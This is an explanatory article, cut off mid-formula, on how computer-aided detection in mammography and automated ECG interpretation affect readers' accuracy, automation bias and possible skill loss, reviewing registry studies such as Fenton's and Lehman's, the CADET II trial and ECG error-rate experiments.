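# How computer aids affect the skill of mammogram and ECG readers

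## How mammograms and ECGs are read with and without a computer

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer mammograms at regular intervals to women without symptoms, to try to find cancers while they are small. In England the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, about 9 for every 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from which doctors diagnose heart attacks and disturbances of rhythm. Both tests need a trained person to interpret the result, and software has long helped with this. Mammogram readers (mostly radiologists, though in Britain some are specially trained radiographers) have worked with computer marks since the late 1990s, and ECG machines have printed a diagnosis for even longer.

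Readers who use a computer aid for years may become worse at the task without it. This is usually called deskilling or skill loss. It is hard to measure, mostly because nearly all the figures that hospitals and screening programmes collect describe how the reader and the software perform together.

### From image to recall decision

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) describes how screening mammograms are read in the north-east of Scotland. Staff take two pictures of each breast, one from above and one from the side. A first reader examines the four images and chooses one of four outcomes: a return to routine screening in three years, a repeat because the pictures are poor, a review because the woman reported symptoms, or a review because something on the images could be cancer. A second reader then examines the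 same images and can view the first reader's opinion. If the two disagree, a third reader, the arbiter, looks at the images and both opinions and decides.

Most women who are recalled, meaning called back for further tests, do not have cancer. De Vries and colleagues analysed 83,265 examinations, of which 3,642 (4.4%) led to recall, and 712 of the recalled women had cancer.

Double reading, in which two people read each mammogram, is the standard in Europe. The English programme requires it, and its reading guidance, *Breast screening*, lets each service choose whether a single arbiter or a small panel settles disagreements. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* conditionally recommend double reading over single reading. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads the mammogram and decides alone.

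*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screens in which the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. Arbitration can remove some of these false alarms, but an arbiter who sees only the disputed cases cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

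A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, but it often isn't. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more with the first reader when the first reader was the more experienced. The records did not show which second readers had opened the first opinion, so the influence is inferred from the pattern of agreement, and pairs who agreed more did not find fewer cancers. Still, even without a computer, readers seem to lean towards an opinion that is already available, at least when they have reason to trust it.

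### How the software marks, scores and diagnoses

*Image analysis in medical imaging* describes the two main signs of cancer on a mammogram, microcalcifications and masses. Microcalcifications are specks, typically a few tenths of a millimetre across or smaller, that tend to occur in clusters. Masses are ill-defined patches, often with strands radiating outwards, that can be nearly as opaque as the healthy tissue around them.

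Early computer-aided detection (CAD) searched mammograms for both masses and clusters of calcifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such system, the ImageChecker M1000, in June 1998. Its entry in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes its purpose as pointing out regions that may deserve a second look after the radiologist has finished the initial reading. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) describes a later version. A scanner digitised each film, and the software analysed the image and displayed a reduced copy with an asterisk over each suspected mass and a triangle over each suspected cluster of calcifications. Larger marks indicated a higher estimated probability that the spot was abnormal.

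Such a system has an adjustable threshold. Gilbert and colleagues set theirs to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications, and at that setting it made an average of 2.5 false marks per examination. Across 1,000 women, that is about 2,500 false marks, in a group where perhaps six to nine women have cancer. Radiologists using early CAD therefore spent most of their effort dismissing marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

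In older machine learning, people commonly chose the features that the software should measure. A deep-learning system works out its own features from examples, building complex ones out of many simple ones (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*). The examples are mammograms with known outcomes, sometimes more than a million of them. The system produces a number for each suspicious region, a number for the whole examination, or both.

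A score for the whole examination can be used in ways that asterisks on the image could not. A screening programme can show the score to the readers, let the software replace one of them, or use the score for triage, which means deciding which examinations people read and how many people read each. The European Commission's guidelines suggest using AI to support two readers and advise against having one reader with AI instead of two without it. They rate the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as very low.

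ECG software produces a diagnosis, whereas a CAD mark on a mammogram only shows the reader where to look and leaves the judgement open. The ECG machine records voltages from electrodes on the limbs and chest, usually as twelve traces. Its program locates each heartbeat, measures the height and length of the waves and the gaps between them, and applies diagnostic criteria to the measurements. Within seconds the doctor has a tracing with a diagnosis such as "atrial fibrillation" printed at the top, usually before looking at the waves. An experienced reader is supposed to check and correct that diagnosis, a step known as overreading, but the doctor who ordered the test may be inexperienced and may act before this check is done.

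### Measuring how well a reader does

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and six have cancer. The reader recalls 40 women, including five of the six with cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 959 | 960 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, which here is 5 ÷ 6, or 83.3%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall, which is 959 ÷ 994, or 96.5%. The recall rate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. The same measures work for ECGs if they are calculated separately for each diagnosis.

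Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, report a sensitivity of 87.6%, a specificity of 90.2% and a recall rate of 10.3% for ordinary digital mammography in American practice. That recall rate is more than twice that of the reader in the table.

The sixth woman goes home with a negative result. If her cancer is found before her next screen, it is an interval cancer. The reader did not necessarily make a mistake, because some interval cancers grow after the screen. Reviewers who know the outcome can see the cancer on the earlier mammogram in only 20–25% of cases, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*.

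Sensitivity also depends on how long researchers wait for interval cancers to appear. The American figures count cancers diagnosed within 12 months, while British women wait three years between screens. In the sample that Gilbert and colleagues used, the original screen had found 85 cancers, seven more surfaced within a year and another 42 in the second and third years. The same readings therefore have a sensitivity of 92% with a one-year wait and 63% with a three-year wait.

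The other common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A reader who recalls more readily will find more cancers but raise more false alarms, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. If the reader gives each woman a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, every possible cut-off yields a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate, and plotting one against the other traces the curve. The area under it is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without, with ties counting as half. The table has only one cut-off, so its curve consists of two straight lines and the area is the average of sensitivity and specificity, (0.833 + 0.965) ÷ 2, or about 0.90. Two readers can have the same area and recall very different numbers of women, so the area alone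 is a poor guide to what happens in a clinic.

All of these measures are unreliable for a single reader. Under English guidance, each reader should report at least 4,000 screening cases a year, which means about 36 cancers at a detection rate of 9 per 1,000. If that reader's sensitivity fell by five percentage points, they would miss roughly two more cancers a year. It would take many years of data or many readers to distinguish that from chance.

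### Assisted, misled and unaided

Assisted performance is how accurately someone reads with the computer output in view. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* is a typical study of it. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of which were negative mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists picked out the cancer in 32.2% of their readings of those 31 cases without CAD and 42.1% with it. They also recalled more of the healthy women, 23.9% with CAD against 16.9% without. These results show the immediate effect of using the software. The study measured unaided reading at only one point in time, so it cannot show the effect of years of use.

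A separate measure is how well readers perform when the aid is wrong, as when the software marks healthy tissue, leaves a cancer unmarked or prints a false diagnosis. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the computer in such cases, against the evidence in the image. Gilbert and colleagues report that readers recalled 82% of the cancers that carried a correctly placed mark and 15% of those that did not. This gap may not reflect automation bias, because the same cancers may have been hard for both the software and the readers to detect. Most of the unmarked cancers were diagnosed only years later, and many had probably left little or nothing to see on the film. To isolate the effect of a missing mark, a researcher has to show comparable readers the same cancer with a mark, without a mark, and without the software.

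Unaided performance after long use is how accurately a reader performs with the software off after years of using it. Only this measure can reveal skill loss, which is a fall in unaided performance. The example of two invented readers shows why the first two measures can't. Both readers found 80% of cancers before they ever used an aid. The figures are percentages of cancers found, and the cases are equally difficult in every column.

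| | Unaided, before | Assisted, now | Aid silent on a cancer, now | Unaided, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80 | 88 | 60 | 80 |
| Reader B | 80 | 88 | 74 | 74 |

Two hypothetical readers, A and B, could not be told apart while using the software. Reader A does badly when the software misses a cancer, because A is reassured when it flags nothing, but A reads as well as ever with the software off. Reader A therefore has automation bias without skill loss. Reader B is not influenced when the software flags nothing and finds as many cancers as without it, but B's unaided detection rate has fallen by six points. An experiment that gives readers wrong advice would show a problem in A but not in B, so treating its results as a test of skill loss would lead to the wrong conclusion about both.

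Long use of a computer aid could also improve a reader's skill. The NHS guidance *Breast screening reporting classification and monitoring of interval cancers* says that reviewing very subtle missed cancers makes readers better at spotting small ones. Readers might learn in the same way when the aid correctly marks something they overlooked. Results from assisted reading would not reveal this improvement either.

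Even a measured fall in unaided performance needs a comparison before anyone can blame the software. Readers age, change jobs and read more or fewer cases, and the images themselves change. In the American data, specificity was 92.2% with tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices instead of one flat picture per view, and 90.2% with ordinary digital mammography. A study that compared readers before and after a change of machine could easily take that gap for a change in skill. The cleanest estimate would come from testing readers without the aid at the start and again some years later, on equally difficult cases, and doing the same with similar readers who never had the aid:

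Skill loss = (fall in unaided performance among users) − (fall in unaided performance among non-users)

Routine records rarely allow this calculation because, once the software is always on, they include only assisted readings. A programme's sensitivity could hold steady for years while its readers' unaided ability improved, declined or stayed the same.

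## What registries and trials found about early CAD in mammography

### Good results in test sets

Early CAD did well in tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists from Tuscany detected about ten percentage points more of the interval cancers when they used CAD, and recalled seven percentage points more of the healthy women. Seventeen of them found more cancers with CAD, and all 19 recalled more healthy women.

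Much of that gain depended on the scoring. The radiologists first read the films alone, then read them again one or two weeks later with a printout of CAD's marks. The researchers let the second reading add recalls but not remove them, because radiologists are not supposed to drop a suspicion when the software marks nothing. In practice, the radiologists often did. For the cancers that CAD left unmarked, they reported a suspicion in 77 readings the first time and only 31 the second time. The researchers counted the 58 extra detections with CAD but not these 46 losses. Counting both would put sensitivity at about 34% with CAD, against 32% without it.

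Even with the favourable rule, the researchers expected little benefit in ordinary screening. The Florence programme missed about a quarter of cancers. Of those missed cancers, 11.9% had been clearly visible on the earlier film and 26.1% had left faint signs. CAD raised detection by 12.4 percentage points in the first group and 8.4 in the second, so the expected gain in the programme's sensitivity was:

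0.25 × (0.119 × 12.4 + 0.261 × 8.4) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

*Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reports a more optimistic figure from a clinic in Texas, where Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey screened 12,860 women over a year and found almost 20% more cancers with CAD. In studies of this design, the radiologist records an opinion without CAD's marks and then immediately looks again with them. The first opinion may not represent how radiologists read without CAD, because they know they will get a second look.

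### How CAD spread

The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but American radiologists still used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Then Congress required Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to pay for it, and Medicare raised the payment in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) reports that the share was 81% in private offices and 70% in hospitals.

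Radiologists seem to have adopted CAD for reasons other than confidence in it. In a survey of 257 radiologists described by Masud and colleagues, 74% thought that a second human reader improved cancer detection and 55% thought that CAD did, yet 72% did not use double reading for screening. A second reading took up a colleague's time and earned the practice nothing extra, whereas insurers paid for CAD. In an editorial quoted in Yee's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011), the biostatistician Donald Berry added that manufacturers built CAD into digital mammography machines, that readers found the marks comforting, and that the marks might help a radiologist defend against a malpractice suit.

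### Fenton's first registry study

The first large study of CAD in ordinary American practice appeared in April 2007. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reported the findings and the alarm they caused. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues used registries in three states that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. Their data covered 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the team could compare those facilities' results with their earlier results and with those of the other 36.

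| | Never used CAD (36 facilities) | Adopters before CAD (7) | Adopters with CAD (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Mammograms of women with cancer | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

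After the seven facilities introduced CAD, they recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 and did 19.7% more biopsies, but the number of cancers they found hardly changed. The kind of cancer they found may have shifted. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000, and detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63, though either change could have been due to chance. A shift towards DCIS would make sense, because early CAD was best at marking calcifications, which are often the only sign of DCIS.

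The evidence on false alarms is much stronger than the evidence on missed cancers, because specificity with CAD was measured in about 31,000 women without cancer and sensitivity in 156 women with it. The true sensitivity with CAD could plausibly have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, which could mean anything from a small loss to a useful gain. Fenton's team estimated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

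The area under the ROC curve, adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without.

### Objections from radiologists

Many radiologists rejected the findings. "This study was set up to fail," Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, told Diagnostic Imaging (2007). She and others argued that the software was out of date and that the readers had not had time to get used to it. Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, objected to pooling the seven adopters with 36 quite different facilities, and thought the ROC curve looked wrong.

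Pooling is less of a concern for the before-and-after comparison, which includes only the seven facilities that adopted CAD. Their patients and radiologists changed little when they introduced it. These facilities had an unusually low recall rate before CAD, so some of the increase could have been a return towards the average. But their rate rose to 13.2%, well above the 11.2% at the other facilities.

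The critics also disagreed about the readers' experience. Nishikawa said the radiologists using CAD were generally more experienced, while Destounis told Ridley they were less experienced. The study's figures support Destounis. Radiologists with under ten years' experience did 26.8% of the reading with CAD at facilities that adopted it, compared with 16.6% of the reading at facilities that never used it.

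Inexperience with CAD is harder to rule out. The facilities had used it for 18 months on average, but some had used it for only two. Fenton replied that dropping the first three months at each facility did not change the results and that the effects did not fade with time. According to the 2008 article by Yee, the study's radiologists had read an average of only 821 examinations with CAD, which is the 31,186 mammograms divided by the 38 radiologists at the seven facilities. That is little practice, and it also means that the study could reveal little about how long-term use affects skill.

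Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that finding the extra DCIS was a benefit because, in his view, most of it would progress to invasive disease. Fenton answered that many of these tumours may grow too slowly to cause harm, and that regular screening might catch others in time without CAD. The dispute bears more on whether CAD was worth having than on how well radiologists could read mammograms.

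### The larger study of 2011

Fenton repeated the study with more facilities and over a longer period, partly because the first one had covered the early days of CAD and had not looked at tumour size or stage. The new study included more than 1.6 million film mammograms taken between 1998 and 2006 at 90 facilities in seven states. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), 154 of the study's 793 radiologists worked at those 25 facilities.

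Specificity fell again, but by less. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.87, so the odds of a healthy woman getting a negative result were 13% lower with CAD. If specificity without CAD is 92%, the odds are 92 to 8, or 11.5. Multiplying by 0.87 gives 10, or a specificity of 90.9%. This agrees with the unadjusted figures Yee gave in 2011, in which the false-positive rate typically rose from 8% to 9%.

The abstract in Cancer.fr's *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* gives an odds ratio for sensitivity with CAD of 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.33). For invasive cancer alone, the odds ratio was 0.96 (0.75 to 1.24). Invasive tumours found with CAD were no smaller and no less advanced than those found without it.

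Fenton's team found no difference in cancer detection after facilities adopted CAD, once they adjusted for the women's characteristics and the year. Without adjustment, the detection rate at these facilities fell from 3.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before CAD to 3.2 after. The study assumed that radiologists at a facility with CAD used it for every mammogram, so it may have counted some unaided readings as CAD readings.

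A third study by Fenton's group, of Medicare patients, was slightly more favourable to CAD. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, women screened at sites with CAD had 17% higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis and no difference in invasive cancer overall. They had 6% higher odds of stage I cancer and 8% lower odds of cancer at stages II to IV. These differences are small and the women were not randomised, but the results suggest earlier diagnosis with CAD.

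### Lehman's study of digital mammography

By the time these results came out, most facilities were replacing film with digital machines, and radiologists had used CAD for years. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied only digital mammograms, taken from 2003 to 2009. Their data covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the examinations.

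| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. Accuracy was no better with CAD on any measure, even after excluding each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. Unlike in Fenton's studies, readings with CAD did not produce more false alarms. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the marks, or the software may have improved, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

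### The 107 radiologists who read both ways

The comparison that matters most for skill involves 107 of these radiologists, who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Comparing each radiologist with themselves removes differences in talent and training. Lehman and colleagues found that the group did worse with the software:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 337,572 | 45,990 |
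| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 83.3% (81.0–85.6) | 89.6% (86.0–93.1) |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman said in Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* that radiologists might be "overly dependent on the technology" and ignore suspicious areas it did not mark. If she is right, this is automation bias, since the same radiologists could find the cancers without its marks.

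These results are also some evidence against a large loss of skill. Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations. If heavy use had badly damaged their ability to read alone, the group's sensitivity without CAD should have been poor, but it was 89.6%. Sensitivity for all examinations without CAD was 87.3%, and most of those examinations were read by the 82 radiologists who never used the software. So the radiologists who used CAD seem to have read at least as well without it as those who never used it.

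This subgroup result is uncertain, partly because it rests on few cancers. About five women per 1,000 in the whole study had cancer, so the 45,990 unaided examinations probably included around 230. A gap of six percentage points then amounts to about 15 cancers, spread over 107 radiologists. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.97, is also very close to no difference, and Lehman and colleagues themselves advise treating the result with caution.

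Radiologists who used CAD less often also contributed a disproportionate share of the unaided examinations. For the same workload, a radiologist who used CAD 60% of the time contributed far more unaided readings than one who used it 98% of the time. The spread of use in the group implies that about a quarter of the radiologists used CAD for less than roughly 70% of their examinations. The 89.6% may therefore mostly describe radiologists who still read without CAD fairly often.

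The sites and the women also differed between readings with and without CAD. Many of these radiologists worked at one place with CAD and another without. In the study as a whole, Asian and Pacific Islander women accounted for 34% of the examinations without CAD and 7% of those with it, which suggests that the clinics were quite different. The researchers adjusted for race, age and the time since the last mammogram, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a cancer easy or hard to see. They also suggest that radiologists may have used CAD more for difficult cases, which would make the software look worse than it was.

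Some of the unaided readings may also date from before the radiologist started using CAD, which was spreading quickly between 2003 and 2009. Those readings would not be evidence of the effects of long use. Nobody measured the same radiologists before they ever used CAD, so a fall from, say, 92% to 89.6% would have gone unnoticed.

The study has no figures for how well another 82 radiologists read without CAD, because they always used it. They were the most likely to lose skill, since they had no regular unaided reading to keep them in practice. The results for the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD suggest that a collapse in ability is unlikely in that group, but don't rule out a small decline. These results also provide almost no evidence about radiologists who always use CAD.

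### More favourable results from Charlotte

Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, reached a more positive conclusion about CAD. His practice had two radiologists read every mammogram until 2003, when it changed to one radiologist with CAD. Gromet (2008), in *Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection to Double Reading of Screening Mammograms*, compared the two periods, using 231,221 mammograms. The same nine radiologists did the first reading in the earlier period and the only reading in the later one. Yee gives these results in the 2008 article:

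| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| Two readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Each of these readers read about 13,200 mammograms with CAD during the study, 16 times as many as the average radiologist in Fenton's first study. A rise in sensitivity from 81.4% to 90.4% with almost no increase in recalls would be an excellent result.

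But the last two columns are hard to reconcile. Sensitivity rose by nine points, yet the radiologists found only 2% more cancers per 1,000 women. Dividing the cancers found by the sensitivity gives the total number of known cancers, which was 5.06 per 1,000 in the double-reading period and 4.65 in the CAD period. Either fewer women had cancer in the later period, or the practice learned of a smaller share of the cancers it had missed. The second possibility would raise measured sensitivity even if reading had not improved. This is a concern because Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, noted that the length of follow-up was unclear and rated the study's quality as low.

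### The English trial

Registry studies can mislead because facilities choose whether to buy CAD. CADET II, a trial in England, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each woman to have her mammogram read by two people, by one person with CAD, or in both ways. Of every 30 women, 28 were assigned to the last group, which provided the main comparison. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the results for 31,057 women at three screening centres.

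In that group the readers found 227 cancers. Two readers found 199 of them, with a recall rate of 3.4%, and one reader with CAD found 198, with a recall rate of 3.9%. The totals were similar, but Azavedo and colleagues report that the two methods agreed on only 170 of the cancers. Only the pair found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found the other 28.

The trial's sensitivity figures, 87.7% for two readers and 87.2% for one with CAD, are based only on the 227 cancers (170 + 29 + 28) that at least one method found. The comparison between the methods is still fair, but the true sensitivity of each was lower because the figures exclude cancers that both missed.

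The result looks much better for CAD than the American results. Double reading usually finds more cancers than single reading, between 5% and 17% more in the research that Azavedo and colleagues cite. If one reader with CAD really matches two readers, CAD must be helping that reader find more cancers. The trial could not measure how many more, because nobody in it read alone without CAD.

The readers' experience and training may explain part of the difference. All the trial's readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. They also had four days of training with CAD, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011). At the facilities that adopted CAD in Fenton's first study, radiologists who read no more than 2,000 mammograms a year read almost half of those interpreted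 with CAD. Marco Rosselli Del Turco, who had worked on the Florence test, warned that less experienced readers would probably recall more women than the trial's readers did, according to ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*. Fenton suggested that earlier positive studies might reflect careful use of CAD according to instructions, while his own showed how radiologists used it in everyday practice.

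Azavedo and colleagues judged the trial to be the only study of adequate quality on the question, but still rated the evidence as insufficient, partly because the readers were so experienced. The trial did not change British practice. Guerriero and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with CAD would save £1,176 in reading time per 1,000 women, but that the equipment, training and extra recalls would cost more, leaving a net cost of £227 per 1,000 women in the largest screening units and £590 in the smallest.

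Like Gromet's comparison, the trial did not test unaided reading after years of CAD use.

### Thousands of false marks for one extra cancer

The number of false marks helps to explain why software that found so many cancers in tests did so little in practice. Lehman and colleagues start from the most optimistic claim, that CAD raises detection by 20%. At that rate, a radiologist who finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women would find about one more. Early CAD placed two to four false marks on an average examination, or 2,000 to 4,000 for each extra cancer found.

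Azavedo and colleagues give a much lower figure of 400 false marks for each true one. The two figures are compatible. At two false marks per examination, the software makes 2,000 false marks when 1,000 women are screened, and if it also correctly marks five cancers, the ratio is 400 to 1. But the radiologist would have found four of those five without CAD, so there are 2,000 false marks for the one additional cancer that CAD helps find.

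If the true gain from CAD is smaller than 20%, there are more false marks for each extra cancer found. In Fenton's first study, detection rose by 0.05 cancers per 1,000 examinations, which may well have been chance. If the rise was real, it would mean one extra cancer in 20,000 examinations, along with 40,000 to 80,000 false marks.

Even a few errors can also produce many recalls. The adopting facilities in that study recalled 31 more women per 1,000 after they began using CAD. With 2,000 to 4,000 false marks per 1,000 women, wrongly accepting one mark in every 65 to 130 would produce that increase. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected, possibly a DCIS.

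Radiologists can rely too much on CAD even though these ratios give them good reason to distrust its marks. A radiologist who ignores most marks can still be reassured when an area has none. Fenton suspected that some radiologists were finding suspicious areas themselves and then deciding against a recall because CAD had not marked them.

### Use after the negative studies

The studies had almost no effect on how many facilities used CAD. *Utilization of Computer-Aided Detection for Digital Screening Mammography in the United States* (2018) reported surveys of random samples of American facilities. Among those with digital machines, 91.4% used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year, with Medicare paying about $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20.

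The wide use of CAD also made skill loss harder to study. By 2016, fewer than one in ten digital mammography facilities in the United States worked without the software, so few could serve as a comparison group.

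## Computer readings of ECGs and the doctors who check them

Reading without a computer became rare much earlier for ECGs than for mammograms. Hospitals began using computer readings of ECGs in the early 1970s, and the number of systems grew from 85 in 1975 to about 15,000 (Hassen, Costea and colleagues, 2015, *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*). Most doctors working today have probably never worked in a hospital where ECGs came without a printed diagnosis. If using an aid for years weakens a reader's own ability, the effect has had longer to develop in ECG reading than in mammography.

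### How often the software is wrong

Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, recorded ECGs from 526 adults in Poland who had reported heart or circulation complaints. They used a single model of machine. Specially trained medical students read each tracing, and two cardiologists then checked it without seeing the computer's reading. About 39% of the computer's readings were wrong. The researchers sorted 193 of these by type of error, and some tracings had more than one:

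| | Reported but absent | Present but not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) | 31 | 43 |
| Conduction disturbances (delayed or blocked electrical signals) | 42 | 28 |
| Rhythm disturbances | 41 | 33 |
| Enlarged heart chambers | 4 | 18 |
| Other | 4 | 3 |

In about one patient in 12, the software missed signs of ischaemia, and in about one in 17, it reported ischaemia when the signs were absent. In a 70-year-old woman, the software missed atrial fibrillation and reported a normal rhythm with two kinds of conduction block.

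The 39% figure is high partly because the participants had health complaints, half of them were over 60, and a wrong statement about the heart's electrical axis counted as a mistake, as did a missed heart attack. The software was wrong for 32% of people under 60 and 46% of the rest. Other samples give very different rates. Kraik and colleagues cite research in which the software misread 206 of 2,072 ECGs, or 10%, whereas the cardiologist in *Errors of Computer Electrocardiography* (1997) corrected 48.4% of 6,938. At one New York hospital, doctors had to revise three quarters of the computer's rhythm readings for patients with pacemakers and 7.8% of those for other patients, according to NewYork-Presbyterian.

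Error rates for a single diagnosis are easier to interpret. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that make blood clot less easily. Atrial flutter is a related rhythm with the same treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covers every ECG that 31 Swedish primary care centres recorded in the first half of 2016. The software diagnosed one of the two rhythms in 988 patients, but three experienced readers found that 89 of them (9%) had neither. The software was wrong in 7% of its fibrillation diagnoses and 34% of its flutter diagnoses. In about half of the false cases, extra heartbeats had made a basically normal rhythm look irregular.

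The centres recorded ECGs from 13,011 patients in that time, of whom roughly 12,100 had neither atrial fibrillation nor flutter. The software wrongly diagnosed one of these rhythms in about 7 of every 1,000 patients who had neither. When it diagnosed fibrillation or flutter, it was right ten times for each time it was wrong. Radiologists had strong grounds for dismissing a mark from early CAD, but a family doctor has good reason to believe a printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so the occasional false one is harder to catch.

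### Experiments with right and wrong diagnoses

Doctors read ECGs faster with a computer diagnosis and, on average, more accurately. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs. The ECGs formed 40 pairs with similar clinical content, and only one ECG in each pair came with the computer's reading. The cardiologists spent 28% less time on those ECGs and agreed more closely with an expert standard, without more false positives. The benefit was greatest for ECGs with many clear-cut diagnoses, perhaps because those take longest to write up.

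In a much larger experiment, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) had 892 doctors, nurses, students and other health workers read 30 ECGs alone, then the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report. Accuracy rose by 15.1%, and readers took 52 seconds less per ECG. Medical students gained most (19.9%), and cardiology fellows (doctors training as cardiologists) gained less (10.9%). But the design was weaker because everyone had already seen the tracings before they got the computer's report, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement, and probably for a good part of the time saved.

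These averages combine the help from correct diagnoses with the harm from wrong ones. A randomised trial by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti in 2003 separated them. Thirty residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) in internal medicine read 23 ECGs, which the researchers had divided into two equally difficult sets. One group had the computer's diagnosis for the first set only, and the other group had it for the second set only. Two cardiologists decided which of the computer's diagnoses were right. Lindow and colleagues give the share of ECGs that the residents read correctly:

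| | Without the computer's diagnosis | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer right | 53% | 68% | +15 points |
| Computer wrong | 57% | 48% | −9 points |

The left-hand column shows that residents working alone did slightly better on the ECGs that the computer got wrong, so those ECGs were no harder for people. This rules out the objection, familiar from mammography, that the computer may get the harder cases wrong, and means that the nine-point loss is the effect of the wrong diagnosis.

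The two changes also make it possible to estimate how good the software must be to help on balance. If *p* is the share of ECGs that it reads correctly, the residents' average change in percentage points is:

15*p* − 9(1 − *p*)

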